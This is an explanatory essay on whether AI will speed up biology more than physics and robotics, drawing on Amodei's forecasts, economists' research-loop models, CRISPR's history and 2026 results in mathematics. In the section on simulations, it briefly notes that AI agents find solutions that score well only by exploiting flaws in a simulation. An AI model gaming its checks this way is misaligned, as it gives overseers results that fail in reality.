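# Whether AI will speed up biology more than physics and robotics

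## What it means for a science to speed up

Artificial intelligence (AI) is now used in most sciences, and many forecasters expect it to change how fast science moves, but they disagree about how much. According to *AI in Science* (Agrawal, McHale and Oettl, 2026), the economist Daron Acemoglu thinks large changes to the process of science are unlikely within ten years. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, forecast in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) that biology and medicine would make 50 to 100 years of progress in five to ten years. Forecasters also disagree about which fields will gain most. Many expect biology to speed up more than physics or robotics. Others put mathematics and computer science first, and some doubt that any laboratory science will speed up much.

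To compare fields at all, one needs a unit of speed and a decision about what to measure with it.

### The acceleration factor

The acceleration factor is the number of years of progress, at the pre-AI pace, that a field makes in one calendar year. At a factor of 10, a field makes 50 years of progress in 5. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) illustrates this factor by compressing the century after 1925 into a decade. In that timeline, people first walk on the moon in mid-1929, and the first atomic bomb test comes around 200 days after the discovery of nuclear fission.

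People who forecast AI progress already use this kind of measure. AI 2027's *Takeoff Forecast*, part of a scenario of very fast AI development, uses an "AI R&D progress multiplier". METR (2025), an organisation that tests what AI systems can do, asked forecasters how likely a factor above 3 would be once AI matched the top human researchers in its own field. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a pilot study of this kind, in which AI forecasting experts gave a median chance of 20% that six years of AI progress would happen in two. Superforecasters, who are generalists with strong forecasting records, gave 8%. Most of these forecasters therefore thought a factor of 3 unlikely, and a factor of 10 is a much bolder prediction.

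The speedup factor is easy to apply when progress can be measured in numbers. Amodei estimates that cancer death rates have fallen by about 2% a year for the last few decades, which amounts to a drop of about 18% over ten years. If progress were 10 times faster, the death rate would drop by about 18% in one year and about 64% in five.

Most scientific progress can't be measured numerically. There is no measure of how well biologists understand the cell, for example, so a forecaster has to imagine what human researchers would have achieved without AI and estimate how soon AI would achieve the same. Amodei does roughly this. Two careful forecasters could easily differ by a factor of two, so any single figure for a whole science is best read as a rough estimate.

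The factor also compares a field only with its own past. "Biology will speed up more than physics" means that biology will exceed its old pace by a larger factor than physics will. That could be true even if physicists made the more important discoveries. The old pace was not steady either, since economists find that research productivity, or progress per researcher, was already falling.

### Output, findings and uses

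Suppose a team wants a small molecule that binds to a malfunctioning protein, an example from Agrawal and colleagues. A list of candidate molecules counts as output, as do papers, hypotheses and computer code. The team has a finding once it has shown in the laboratory that one of the molecules binds, with strong enough evidence for other people to build on the result. The finding has a use once it leads to a medicine that patients take.

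Research output, findings and medicines reaching patients can speed up by very different amounts. A hypothetical drug laboratory can test 100 molecules a month, of which 2 usually bind to their target. AI then supplies a hundred times as many candidates, and better ones, so that 10 of every 100 tested bind. The laboratory still tests only 100 a month, so the acceleration factor is 100 for output but 5 for findings. If human trials take as long as before, the factor for medicines reaching patients over the next few years is still about 1. Quoting only one of these factors as the speed-up of drug research will mislead people.

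DeBardeleben (2026), in *When Scientific Cognition Is No Longer Scarce*, similarly distinguishes candidate knowledge from validated knowledge, and thinks candidate knowledge could grow much faster. OpenAI's figures show how hard it is to turn candidate knowledge into validated knowledge. The company reports a record number of experiments per active experimenter in its research organisation. DeBardeleben points out that extra computing power may explain part of that rise, and that more experiments do not necessarily mean more progress.

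How much a science speeds up also depends on how broad the goal is. *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (Jones, 2025) models how AI affects research and leaves the goal open. It could be the structure of one protein, a new drug for a specific cancer, or longer life for everyone. AI has already changed the narrowest of these. AlphaFold, a system that predicts a protein's folded shape from its amino acid sequence, earned its creators a share of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. Two forecasters can give very different factors for "biology" even if they agree about what AI will do, because one is thinking of protein structures and the other of life expectancy.

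### The research loop

A line of research goes round a loop. Somebody picks a question, has an idea about the answer, designs a test, carries it out and interprets the result, which usually raises the next question. Agrawal and colleagues model four stages of this and multiply them together:

research productivity = question generation × idea generation × design × testing

In this formula, doubling any one stage doubles the whole, and a stage close to zero pulls the whole toward zero. Real research is messier, since a failed experiment may expose a flaw in the design, and a surprising one may send the scientist back to the literature, as DeBardeleben notes. But the loop still helps show what researchers wait for, and the wait for a test varies enormously.

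A cell biologist might suspect that macrophages, immune cells that swallow microbes, fight infection worse without peroxisomes, the small compartments that break down fats. To test this, the biologist could use the gene-editing tool CRISPR to disable *Pex19*, a gene that cells need to build peroxisomes. *An efficient and cost-effective method for disrupting genes in RAW264.7 macrophages* (Hossain and O'Connor, 2024) gives a protocol for this sort of edit in mouse cells, which takes five to six weeks. The cells spend 22 or 23 of those days growing. They sit for a day after the editing tool goes in, then for seven days while a drug kills the cells that failed to take up the tool. Single cells then need twelve days to grow into colonies, and the colonies need two or three more to multiply. The biologist has to wait until then to confirm that the Pex19 protein is gone, infect the cells and interpret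 the results.

A laboratory that ran such edits one at a time would finish nine or ten a year, but it can run many at once. Hossain and O'Connor targeted seven genes, with up to three guides (short sequences that steer CRISPR to its target) for each. With three of the guides, none of the three or four colonies they sequenced carried an edit, so some of the work would have to be repeated. Experiments on cells are also among the faster ones in biology. Amodei estimates that animal experiments can take months and experiments on people often take years.

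In particle physics the question might be whether the Higgs boson interacts with itself as current theory predicts. A theorist has an idea for how it might not. Physicists then design a test by working out which proton collisions would reveal the difference and how many they need. To carry out the test, they run the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), the ring-shaped accelerator at CERN, near Geneva, and count those collisions. Its latest run ended in June 2026 after four years, CERN Courier (2026) reports. The machine is now shut for an upgrade, and CMS (2026), the team behind one of its detectors, expects to record its next collisions in 2030. Testing an idea takes even longer if it needs a new machine. CERN's council approved the LHC in December 1994, and the first beams circulated in September 2008, according to CERN's *The Large Hadron Collider is embarking on its most ambitious upgrade yet*.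 Physicists can test some ideas with existing data, and the CMS team will keep analysing recorded collisions throughout the shutdown.

Robotics experiments can be much quicker. Suppose an engineer wants to know whether a robot hand would drop fewer cups if it could feel them slipping, so the engineer writes control software that reacts to slip and compares it with the old software. If the old version succeeds 90% of the time and the new one 95%, the comparison needs about 430 attempts with each to meet the usual statistical standards (a 5% chance of a false alarm and an 80% chance of catching a real difference). At thirty seconds an attempt, one robot finishes both sets in just over seven hours. Working out why the remaining 5% of cups fell may take longer than the test. Other robotics tests are far slower. Finding out whether a joint survives a year of factory work takes about a year, unless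 engineers trust a shorter, harsher trial instead.

### What the three fields include

Biology is the study of living things, from molecules to ecosystems, while medicine prevents and treats disease. Showing that a protein drives a tumour is biology, and a clinical trial of a drug against that protein is medicine. Forecasts often treat the two as one, as Amodei's does. MacAskill and Moorhouse separate them. They list computational biology, which uses computers to study biological data and models, among the fields that AI would speed up more, and drug development among those it would speed up less.

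Physics is at least as mixed. It includes pen-and-paper theory, computer simulations of stars or fluids, tabletop experiments, telescopes, and colliders that take decades to plan and build. Forecasters who call physics slow usually use particle physics as their example. Amodei does, as do MacAskill and Moorhouse. Agrawal and colleagues contrast "data-rich biology" with "anomaly-sparse physics", where an anomaly is an observation that existing theory cannot explain and so gives researchers a question to start from. Neither point is much evidence about simulation. *The AI-Enabled Scientific Frontier* (2026), which compares AI with older methods of analysis, found that AI tended to match or beat conventional scientific computing at a much lower cost. A single acceleration factor for "physics" would average over work that has very little in common.

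Robotics is engineering as well as science. Roboticists establish general findings, such as why a walking machine stays upright, but much of the time their aim is to build a machine that works. Findings are therefore closer to practical use than they are in biology, although manufacturing the machine cheaply and keeping it running in people's homes can take much more work. The field covers both bodies (motors, joints, hands, sensors) and the software that controls them, and the two need not advance at the same speed. Robots are also used in other sciences. Discoveries that biologists make with a robot that moves liquids between test tubes belong to biology, even though the robot is a product of robotics.

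### Powerful AI, and AI in December 2026

Forecasts of large speedups assume AI much more capable than a chatbot. Amodei calls it "powerful AI" and summarizes it as "a country of geniuses in a datacenter". His definition, which he repeated in *The Adolescence of Technology* in January 2026, describes a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields, including biology, mathematics and engineering. It can do whatever a remote worker can do with a keyboard, a microphone and the internet, including ordering materials and directing experiments. It works by itself on tasks that last hours, days or weeks. It has no body, but it can operate robots and laboratory equipment through a computer. It runs as millions of copies, which can work separately or together, and each copy absorbs information and acts at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed.

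That speed of 10 to 100 describes how fast the system thinks and acts, not how much it accelerates a science. A copy that thinks a hundred times faster than a biologist still waits twelve days for its colonies to grow, unless it finds a way to do without them. Amodei allows for this in his definition, writing that the response time of the physical world may limit such a system.

As of December 2026, AI does a good part of the computer work in research. It surveys literature, proposes hypotheses, writes and runs code, sets up simulations and analyses the results, and it has solved hundreds of open problems in mathematics. By mid-August, agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own) worked 3.1 eight-hour days for every human workday at OpenAI's research organisation, according to figures DeBardeleben cites. In machine learning, where the experiments are software, a system from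 Sakana AI goes from an initial idea to a draft paper. Laboratory science still depends more on people. Google's Co-Scientist generates and ranks biomedical hypotheses, for example about new uses for existing drugs, but in the tests DeBardeleben describes, human experts chose which ones to try in the laboratory.

### Four views on who gains most

There are four main views about what happens to the different sciences as AI improves. They overlap, and one person can hold more than one.

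- Biology gains most, because better thinking would bring many more of the rare discoveries, such as gene editing, that the rest of the field builds on; this is Amodei's position.
- Fields in which a computer can check the answer gain most, so mathematics and computer science pull ahead of every laboratory science, as DeBardeleben and *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) suggest, at least for the early years.
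- Slow steps such as experiments and clinical trials hold back every experimental science, biology included, however good the thinking becomes, a possibility that Jones works out mathematically.
- AI speeds up the experiments too, by improving methods, instruments and laboratories, so that a field's limits loosen over time, which Amodei also expects.

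## The view that biology gains most

Amodei reached his forecast for biology by asking how much, and how soon, greater intelligence helps with a given task. The idea comes from economics. An air force needs planes as well as pilots, so it gains little by hiring more pilots once it has no spare planes. Amodei calls the speedup a task gets from more or better thinking, when nothing else changes, the "marginal returns to intelligence". He expects these returns to be high for some tasks and low for others, depending on what else the task needs.

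### Five limits on intelligence

Amodei lists five things that limit what intelligence can do:

- Speed of the outside world: cells, animals and hardware run at their own pace. Experiments also show serial dependence, meaning that scientists often cannot choose one until an earlier one has given its result. A project such as a cancer cure may therefore have a minimum duration that no amount of intelligence can shorten.
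- Need for data: where data are missing, better thinking does not replace them.
- Intrinsic complexity: in a chaotic system, such as three bodies orbiting one another, small errors grow exponentially. Even an enormous increase in computing power lets people predict only slightly further ahead.
- Constraints from humans: laws, habits and governments slow things down. Amodei's examples include nuclear power and supersonic flight, which worked technically but had much less impact than they might have had.
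- Physical laws: nothing travels faster than light, and a chip can hold only so many transistors per square centimetre before they become unreliable.

He expects these limits, except for the physical laws, to loosen over time. For instance, AI might devise a test on cells in a dish that replaces an experiment on live animals.

The first three limits all apply to biology. Cell cultures can take days or weeks. Data are plentiful but often poor in quality. When Amodei collected data on proteins with a mass spectrometer, they were noisy and did not show which type of cell, or which part of it, a protein came from. The chemistry of human metabolism is so complex that biologists struggle to isolate the effect of any one part. Human constraints apply later, at clinical trials. Going by this list alone, biology looks like a poor candidate for a large speedup. Amodei acknowledges that many biologists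 have long thought so, because they expect AI to improve the analysis of their data but not the data themselves.

### From one big discovery a year to ten

Amodei replies that these biologists are picturing the wrong kind of AI. He means a "virtual biologist" that does all of a biologist's work, including designing experiments, running them through laboratory robots or by instructing people, and inventing new methods.

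Amodei's argument depends mostly on new methods. He estimates that biologists make about one major discovery a year, usually a tool or technique for measuring living things or changing them precisely, and that these discoveries arguably drive more than half of the field's progress. His examples include CRISPR, advanced microscopes, cheap genome sequencing, mRNA vaccines and CAR-T therapy, which reprograms a patient's immune cells to attack cancer. Such tools help researchers get around the shortage of good data and the complexity of living things. He thinks biologists could make these discoveries at ten times the present rate, or faster, if there were many more talented and creative researchers.

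He gives three reasons. A small number of people make most of these discoveries, often several each, which suggests that the discoveries depend more on skill than on luck or long experiments. Many could have been made years earlier. And successful projects were often cheap, or afterthoughts that few considered promising, which suggests that ingenuity mattered more than money.

The first and third reasons are weaker than they look. Scientists who make one big discovery get more funding, better equipment and stronger students, which may partly explain a second success. People remember the cheap projects that worked, but many others took up laboratory time and led nowhere. Some items on Amodei's list were also expensive. Sequencing became cheap after the Human Genome Project, which cost roughly $3 billion, and years of engineering by companies. The second reason is easier to check, because the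 history of a discovery shows what its discoverers were waiting for.

Amodei also believes that hundreds of these discoveries remain to be made, and that most do not depend on one another, so AI could pursue many at once. Ten a year for five to ten years would total 50 to 100 discoveries, which is consistent with his estimate of how many remain.

Amodei concludes that powerful AI would give biology and medicine the next 50 to 100 years of progress in 5 to 10 years, an acceleration factor of about 10. This also assumes that routine progress speeds up, or that big discoveries account for nearly all progress. If big discoveries drive half of progress and come ten times as often, while the other half continues at its old pace, biology as a whole would speed up by a factor of 5.5 (half of 10 plus half of 1), which would still be extraordinary. Amodei writes that everything else in biology and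 medicine "mostly follows from" the big discoveries, but he offers less support for this than for the tenfold rate.

### Why not a century in one year

Amodei is very sceptical that biology could make 100 years of progress in one year, but he is open to 1,000 years of progress in 5 to 10 years, which is 100 to 200 times the normal rate. These positions are consistent because he thinks the obstacle is a fixed delay. Scientists have to repeat some experiments and hardware designs a certain number of times to learn what they cannot work out by logic alone.

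Suppose a new therapy needs three rounds of animal experiments, each lasting six months and depending on the one before. The therapy takes 18 months however clever the researchers are. Given enough laboratories, a million copies of an AI could direct many such projects at once, but they would have little to show after the first year. The results would all arrive six months later. An acceleration factor for biology therefore depends on the period measured, and Amodei's figure of 10 is an average over most of a decade.

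### What Amodei wrote about physics and robotics

Amodei never ranks the sciences, though people often credit him with placing biology at the top and physics and robotics below. The only branch of physics he discusses as a field of research is particle physics, which he uses as an example of the need for data. He writes that particle physicists are ingenious and have many theories, but accelerators produce too little data to choose between the theories. He doubts that superintelligent physicists would do "drastically better", except perhaps by getting a bigger accelerator built sooner.

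He gives no rate for robotics. He lists it, with manufacturing and energy, among the many areas where powerful AI could do good, and then leaves it aside. Two of his remarks hint at a slower pace. He says the outside world limits how fast work on hardware can go, as it does for work on cells, and he expects people to keep an advantage over AI in physical work for "a significant time".

Amodei picked the essay's five areas because he thought they could most directly improve human life, and he has worked in two of them, biology and neuroscience, so his choice of topics is not evidence of a ranking either. He has not compared biology with physics and robotics, but it is reasonable to read his argument as implying that biology will speed up more, since he gives a large factor for biology and reasons for doubt about colliders.

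### What held up CRISPR

CRISPR is Amodei's main example of a discovery that came late. He writes that people had known about this part of the bacterial immune system since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise it could be used to edit genes. If a lack of insight caused the whole delay, a sufficiently clever reader of the literature could have worked out how to edit genes around 1990.

But biologists knew much less than that in the 1980s. In 1987, researchers at Osaka University were sequencing a gene in the bacterium *E. coli* when they found a short piece of DNA repeated several times, separated by unrelated pieces now called spacers. They did not know what the repeats were for. Bacteria copy many of their spacers from viruses that attack them. Researchers could have noticed this by comparing enough spacers with enough virus DNA, but in 1987 there was far too little sequence data.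 Nobody published the complete genome of a free-living organism until 1995.

Three groups independently reported the match in 2005. One of them, led by Francisco Mojica at the University of Alicante, had checked about 4,500 spacers and found that only 88 resembled known DNA, so the databases were barely good enough even then. The data had probably just become sufficient, since three groups are unlikely to have had the same insight in the same year by chance.

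Seven years of laboratory work followed. In 2007 scientists at the food company Danisco showed that bacteria became resistant to a virus after picking up spacers from it. In 2008 Luciano Marraffini and Erik Sontheimer showed that CRISPR attacks DNA, and they pointed out that it might be useful outside bacteria. So people had the idea of repurposing CRISPR four years before anyone showed how to do it, but they lacked a simple version of the machinery and a full list of its parts. In 2011 Emmanuelle Charpentier's team described one essential part, a small RNA molecule. In 2012 Charpentier, Jennifer Doudna and their colleagues showed that they could direct the cutting protein Cas9 to a DNA sequence of their choice.

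Some of the history supports Amodei. Several journals rejected Mojica's paper, which came out more than a year after he first submitted it. Better researchers would probably have spotted the match a few years sooner, and they could have run more of the later experiments at the same time. At a generous guess, they would have needed about 15 years instead of 25, most of them spent waiting for sequence data. In Amodei's other example, mRNA vaccines, scientists refused to back a promising idea. AI would help there only if it also changed who gets laboratory time and money.

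None of this refutes the tenfold claim, which is about how many discoveries biologists make each year, not how long each one takes. That claim depends on how many discoveries are possible with existing data. The data available in 1990 were not enough to discover CRISPR, but by about 2000 they may have been. Biologists have far more sequence data now, so AI may have more to find. Mion (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO says AI could cure most major diseases within next decade* that Claude, Anthropic's AI model, had discovered a molecular machine that may be a new gene-editing mechanism. As with CRISPR before 2012, biologists would still have to show in the laboratory that they can edit genes with it.

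### The economists' version

Agrawal, McHale and Oettl also expect biology to gain more than physics, or at least more than theoretical physics. They get there by a different route, through the four stages of research that they multiply together. For each scientist on a team:

new ideas per period = α × (β × A) × γ × δ

Here α is the chance that the team comes up with a question in a given period, and A is the number of ideas that already exist. The product β × A is the chance that the team combines some of those ideas into a new one worth pursuing. The term γ is the chance that a test of a design succeeds, and δ is the number of tests one scientist can run in a given period.

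The idea stage involves searching through combinations of existing ideas. Ten ideas can be combined in 1,023 ways, and thirty in more than a billion. No team can look at them all, so Agrawal and colleagues assume that the number a team effectively searches grows only in proportion to A. This assumption keeps their formula in line with standard models of economic growth.

AI has its clearest effect on γ, the chance that any one test succeeds. In the drug example, exactly one molecule in a huge collection binds to the malfunctioning protein, so a team that picks molecules at random has almost no chance on each test. A model trained on molecules that bound to similar proteins can pick candidates that are much more likely to bind. The team needs 1/γ tests on average, so if AI raises γ from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 50, the average falls from 1,000 tests to 50.

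This works best where the model has many past examples to learn from. Agrawal and colleagues cite Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who says a problem suits AI when it has too many possible answers to try them all, a clear goal to train the model on, and enough data, which can come from simulations. Much of genomics and protein research meets all three conditions. In theoretical physics the difficulty tends to come earlier, at α and β. Physicists have few anomalies to base new questions on, and they have to invent explanations in areas where a model has no similar cases to learn from.

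Agrawal and colleagues give no numbers for either field. They expect AI to help experimental physicists find patterns and anomalies in large datasets, so they do not treat all of physics as slow.

Their formula also caps the gains from better design, because γ is a probability and cannot exceed 1. If 2 of every 100 molecules that a laboratory tests now bind to their target, perfect design would multiply the number of successes by 50. After that, the laboratory could get more successes only by testing more molecules. Agrawal and colleagues warn that testing may become a bottleneck in medicine, where new treatments still need clinical trials.

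The economists and Amodei disagree most about judgment. Agrawal and colleagues define it as the ability to tell what matters about a situation, practically and morally, and include skill at guessing causes and seeing analogies. They assume that good judgment across the full range of scientific tasks will remain hard for AI for about ten years, so they model AI as a tool that makes human scientists more productive. Amodei's powerful AI would have better judgment than the best scientists. The two forecasts also differ in scale. The economists would call a rise in long-term growth from 2% to 4% a year transformational.

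If powerful AI arrives within those ten years, much of the economists' case for expecting slow progress in theoretical physics disappears, because AI could supply the questions and ideas itself. Progress in mathematics already counts against their assumption. In March 2026 they grouped mathematics with theoretical physics as a field where AI struggles to produce fundamentally new insights, but by December AI had solved hundreds of open mathematical problems. Amodei's point about particle physics holds however capable AI becomes, because physicists still need collisions to test even a good theory.

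### Critics who think the forecast is too low

Some critics think Amodei's forecast is much too cautious. It covers the 5 to 10 years after powerful AI arrives, and they read it as assuming that AI stays a little above the best humans throughout. But AI that good could design better AI and help build the chips and power stations to run more of it. By the fifth year, there might be far more AI systems than at the start, and each might be far more capable.

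Amodei says in a footnote that he thinks AI probably will build better AI, but that this will matter less than people imagine because other limits will eventually determine the pace. The critics reply that nobody has ever applied so much thinking to those limits, so nobody can be confident that they will hold. They suggest, for instance, that capable robots could run experiments at least ten times faster than people do. That seems possible for work that now waits for a technician, but robots would not make mouse cells divide any faster, so a laboratory would also need new methods that avoid that wait.

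In another footnote, Amodei suggests that the pace he describes is probably close to the most that society could absorb without extreme turbulence. His forecast may therefore reflect both what AI could do and what he thinks people could cope with.

Amodei expects biology to speed up because a few general tools overcome its difficulties, but other sciences have such tools too. A much cheaper way of accelerating particles could do for particle physics what cheap sequencing did for biology, and AI might find one. To show that biology will still speed up more, Amodei would have to argue that such tools are rarer in other fields or take longer to build there. That is plausible for colliders, which take decades to build, but much less plausible for the software that controls robots, which engineers can change in an afternoon.

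### What Amodei wrote in 2026

Amodei still holds the forecast, and some of his later versions are bolder. He wrote in *The Adolescence of Technology* in January 2026 that the world would probably get a "century of scientific and economic progress compressed into a decade". In 2024 he had made this claim only for biology and medicine, including neuroscience. The new wording covers science in general and, taken literally, leaves no gap between biology and other fields. He had also become less sure that physical work would stay with humans for long. He argued that powerful AI would speed up the development of robots and then control them, so the delay might not "buy much" time.

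Amodei has grown more worried about what happens after a discovery. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he warns that drug regulators, who typically spend 7 to 8 years on a candidate, will be unable to handle the number of candidates AI produces unless governments reform the system.

The starting point of the forecast has also moved. In 2024, the 5 to 10 years began when powerful AI arrived. In September, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI could cure most major diseases "in the next 5–10 years", which means by 2031 to 2036. He had implied the same dates in October 2024, when he wrote that the medical advances would come 7 to 12 years later on an aggressive timeline. His usual forecast now matches what was then his fast scenario.

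In the same essay, Amodei wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build the next generation of AI. The critics had expected this and thought it would matter a great deal. Amodei did not shorten his medical forecast in response. He called for AI companies to slow down, and thought even an extra year or two would make AI much safer.

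Amodei gave the boldest version of this view in November 2026, in a video for investors ahead of Anthropic's stock market listing (EconoTimes, *Amodei Says AI Could Make Four Diseases Less Intractable*). Reece (2026), in *Disease relics*, reports him saying that cancer, Alzheimer's, heart disease and mental illness will be "relics of the past", he thinks in less than a decade. He was more careful about each of them in 2024. He thought that cancer deaths might fall by 95% or more while some rare cancers persisted, that doctors might prevent Alzheimer's but struggle to reverse existing damage, that heart disease treatment would improve, and that most mental illness could probably be cured. He also called these predictions guesses made without a rigorous method. Agrawal and colleagues suggest discounting the forecasts of AI company heads, who may be too optimistic and who raise money more easily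 when investors expect fast progress. The discount should be larger for the investor video than for the 2024 essay, where Amodei gave reasons that readers can check.

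## The view that fields checked by computer gain most

The most famous problems that AI solved in 2026 were in mathematics and computer science, although Amodei expects great things from AI in biology. One explanation is that results in these two fields take the least time and money to check. A computer can check many proofs and programs within seconds, while a biologist may need weeks to check a claim about a cell. People who favour this explanation think that the time and money needed for checking matter more than the subject in determining which fields speed up first.

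Demis Hassabis made a similar point at Davos in January 2026, in a discussion with Amodei that the World Economic Forum later released as a podcast. He said coding and mathematics were easier to automate, partly because their output is verifiable. In parts of natural science, he said, "you won't necessarily know" whether a new compound or a prediction about physics is correct until you test it. He treated both chemistry and physics as slower to automate, and he did not say that biology would be faster than either.

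### From a candidate proof to the next attempt

Lean is a programming language in which people and AI systems write proofs that a computer can check. Take the rule that the first n odd numbers add up to n², so that 1 + 3 + 5 = 3². An AI writes the rule in Lean and then a proof in two parts. The first part covers n = 1. The second shows that if the rule holds for some number k, it also holds for k + 1, which comes down to this equation:

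k² + (2k + 1) = (k + 1)²

The AI first tries a routine that handles only linear equations, which fails because of the squares. Lean returns an error message with the line number and the equation that still lacks a proof. The AI then tries a routine that multiplies out brackets, and Lean accepts the proof. Each check takes about a second on an ordinary computer.

Research-level proofs take much longer to write and check, but the loop is the same, and nobody has to wait for a delivery or an instrument between attempts. People do have to make sure that the theorem in Lean is the one they meant, as Yates (2026) points out in *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths*. Companies also train their models partly by rewarding correct answers to problems with checkable answers, so easy checks produce better models as well as more proofs.

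The *Pex19* experiment, in which a biologist disables a gene in mouse immune cells, takes five to six weeks. One computer could run about 300,000 ten-second Lean checks in five weeks. The biologist also learns less from a failure. If no colony carries the edit, the guide may have been poor, the editing tool may not have entered the cells, or the cells may not survive without the gene. The biologist has to run more experiments to find out which.

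Biological tests can also give wrong answers. In *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery*, Zitnik and four co-authors (2026) write that AI in biomedicine has to learn from "sparse, delayed, and noisy feedback". Noise is most harmful when AI produces many hypotheses and few of them are true. If 10 out of 1,000 hypotheses are true, and a laboratory test catches 80% of the true ones but also passes 5% of the false ones, the laboratory gets 8 true positives and about 50 false ones. Only about one positive in seven is real. Testing all 58 again would leave about 6 true hypotheses and 2 or 3 false ones.

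The proof checker Lean almost never accepts a false proof, so an AI can write a thousand bad proofs for every good one and lose only computing time. A biology laboratory that worked this way would spend nearly all its money on false leads, so it needs better ideas from AI much more than it needs more ideas.

Few AI systems run the whole research cycle with physical experiments. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems that do research, found only nine that went from idea to test to next idea by themselves. Software checked the results in seven. Only one, the 2020 materials-science system CAMEO, had outside validation from physical experiments.

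Biologists can use the results of each experiment to improve the next round of designs when they have a fast test. In *Aptamers as a sandbox for lab-in-the-loop agentic molecular discovery* (2026), AI agents worked through several rounds of laboratory tests on aptamers, here short strands of DNA that bind to a target. The researchers had a quick test that measured many strands at once, including those that failed to bind. When the designs also began binding to the wrong targets, the agents found the cause in the raw sequencing data and switched to strands with different structures.

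Fast feedback is less useful to an AI that has not learned to use it. *Biology-in-the-loop* (2026) looked at CRISPR screens, in which biologists disable many genes to find the few that affect a trait. Every language model in the study did worse when the researchers hid which genes had mattered, so the models were learning from the results. But a model trained specifically for this task gained much more from the feedback.

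### What stays scarce when reasoning is cheap

DeBardeleben, who works at Los Alamos National Laboratory, argues that if AI were better, faster and cheaper than people at nearly all the work scientists do on a computer, four things would stay scarce and limit science: good choices about which questions to pursue, access to the physical world, evidence strong enough to support a claim, and institutions that can take responsibility for decisions.

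One of the paper's examples is a search for a material that can survive extreme conditions. AI agents propose 10,000 compositions, and simulations cut the list to 40. The laboratory picks six to make, but the instrument schedule has room for only two.

DeBardeleben considers the objection that AI should also make it easier to choose questions and weigh evidence, since both are kinds of reasoning. The reply is that reasoning cannot supply a measurement that nobody has made, or the authority to accept a risk. That is right, but it doesn't settle how many new measurements a science needs. Better reasoning might get the same answer from a tenth as many. The argument also serves the interests of a national laboratory, since it implies that facilities like those at Los Alamos will become more valuable.

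Mathematicians rarely need such facilities, and DeBardeleben uses the degree-diameter problem to show how fast they can make progress. If each airport in a country may have direct flights to at most three others, and every journey must take at most two flights, the largest possible network has ten airports. For most higher limits nobody knows the answer, so mathematicians keep a public table of the largest networks found so far, with a cell for each of 126 combinations of the two limits. By October 7, 2026, they had replaced records 192 times that year, in 80 of the 126 cells.

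A computer can check a new record quickly by counting the links and measuring the longest journey. DeBardeleben warns that the log for earlier years is incomplete and does not prove that AI caused the surge. The number of new records also doesn't show how much larger each new network was. The difficulty of verification varies a lot even within this one mathematical problem, since it is easy to check that a network breaks the record but can be extremely hard to prove that no larger one exists.

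In many sciences, researchers can try out ideas in a simulation, a check that falls somewhere between a proof and a laboratory test. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* recommends using simulations to filter ideas, but not to replace experiments entirely. Simulations are often crude, and AI agents are good at finding solutions that score well only because of a flaw in the simulation. A robot trained in simulation might learn to walk by exploiting an error in how the software models friction, and then fall over on a real floor.

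### What this implies for biology, physics and robotics

If AI helps most where results are easiest to check, ranking biology, physics and robotics as whole fields makes little sense, because each includes both easy and difficult checks. A biologist can take minutes to test a genome-search program, but needs weeks to test a gene edit and years to test a drug. A theoretical physicist can check some calculations by computer, but a colleague who needs new collisions from the LHC has to wait until about 2030.

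An engineer can compare two versions of a robot hand's software in about seven hours, more than a hundred times faster than the *Pex19* edit. This kind of robotics should therefore speed up more than cell biology, contrary to the common forecast. Amodei could accept these figures and still disagree, because he expects biologists to invent cheaper ways of checking. Biologists have already cut the cost of sequencing a human genome by several orders of magnitude.

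### The results of autumn 2026

The main evidence for this view comes from mathematics and computer science. OpenAI gave about 4,000 open problems to an unreleased model, and on October 6 it released 722 manuscripts covering 372 of them. Dent (2026), in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, reports that most results came from one prompt to one AI agent. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* reports average computing use of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, very roughly estimate the cost of that at $100 to $1,000.

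OpenAI counts 63% of the 372 as full solutions and another 27% as solutions of special cases. The model fully solved about 6% of the 4,000 open problems it attempted. A human mathematician who spent three hours on each would probably solve a handful at most.

The result that took the most computing concerns the zeros of the Riemann zeta function, which determine how evenly the prime numbers are spread. The model proved that no zero has a real part above 7/8, a version of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis. It follows that the number of primes below x differs from the predicted number by at most roughly x^(7/8). The full Riemann hypothesis, which says that all the nontrivial zeros have a real part of exactly 1/2, would lower this limit to roughly x^(1/2). For x = 10^16, the two limits are about 10^14 and 10^8.

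*OpenAI Math Collection* (2026) also lists 40 groups of results in the theory of computing, including faster ways to multiply whole numbers and matrices. The standard method for multiplying two n-by-n matrices takes about n³ steps, while the new one takes roughly n^2.25 when n is very large.

Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved the full Riemann hypothesis, open since 1859, with Claude and released the proof on November 20 as 17 million lines of Lean. That is probably more than all the Lean code people have ever written, according to Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, cites a report that Alpöge guided Claude through months of repeated attempts.

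Checking the proof took a day. In *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the Lean and Mathlib communities, who maintain the language and its library of mathematics, certified four things: the hypothesis is stated correctly in the library, the code compiles, it proves exactly that statement, and the proof is valid. The last check depends on Lean's kernel, the small program that inspects every proof. Breitner (2026) explains in *Riemann con leche* that a bug in the kernel could let a false proof through, and that AI had recently become very good at finding such bugs. So the communities also ran several independent checkers, two of which have been formally proved never to accept a false proof.

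Checking used to be far slower. Thomas Hales announced a proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to stack spheres, in 1998. After several years of work, the referees said they were 99% certain it was right.

These results fit the verification view, but Lean played a smaller part in them than it does in the simple loop. Signal Desk's *‘Pure insanity’* (2026) reports that OpenAI had Lean versions of the main results for only 300 of 719 manuscripts, so a model may have produced many of the others without a complete formal check. By October 8 OpenAI had removed three papers over a sign error, the kind of mistake that Lean catches. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, from August, describes finding solutions first, for about $2,000 in total, and writing the Lean proofs afterwards.

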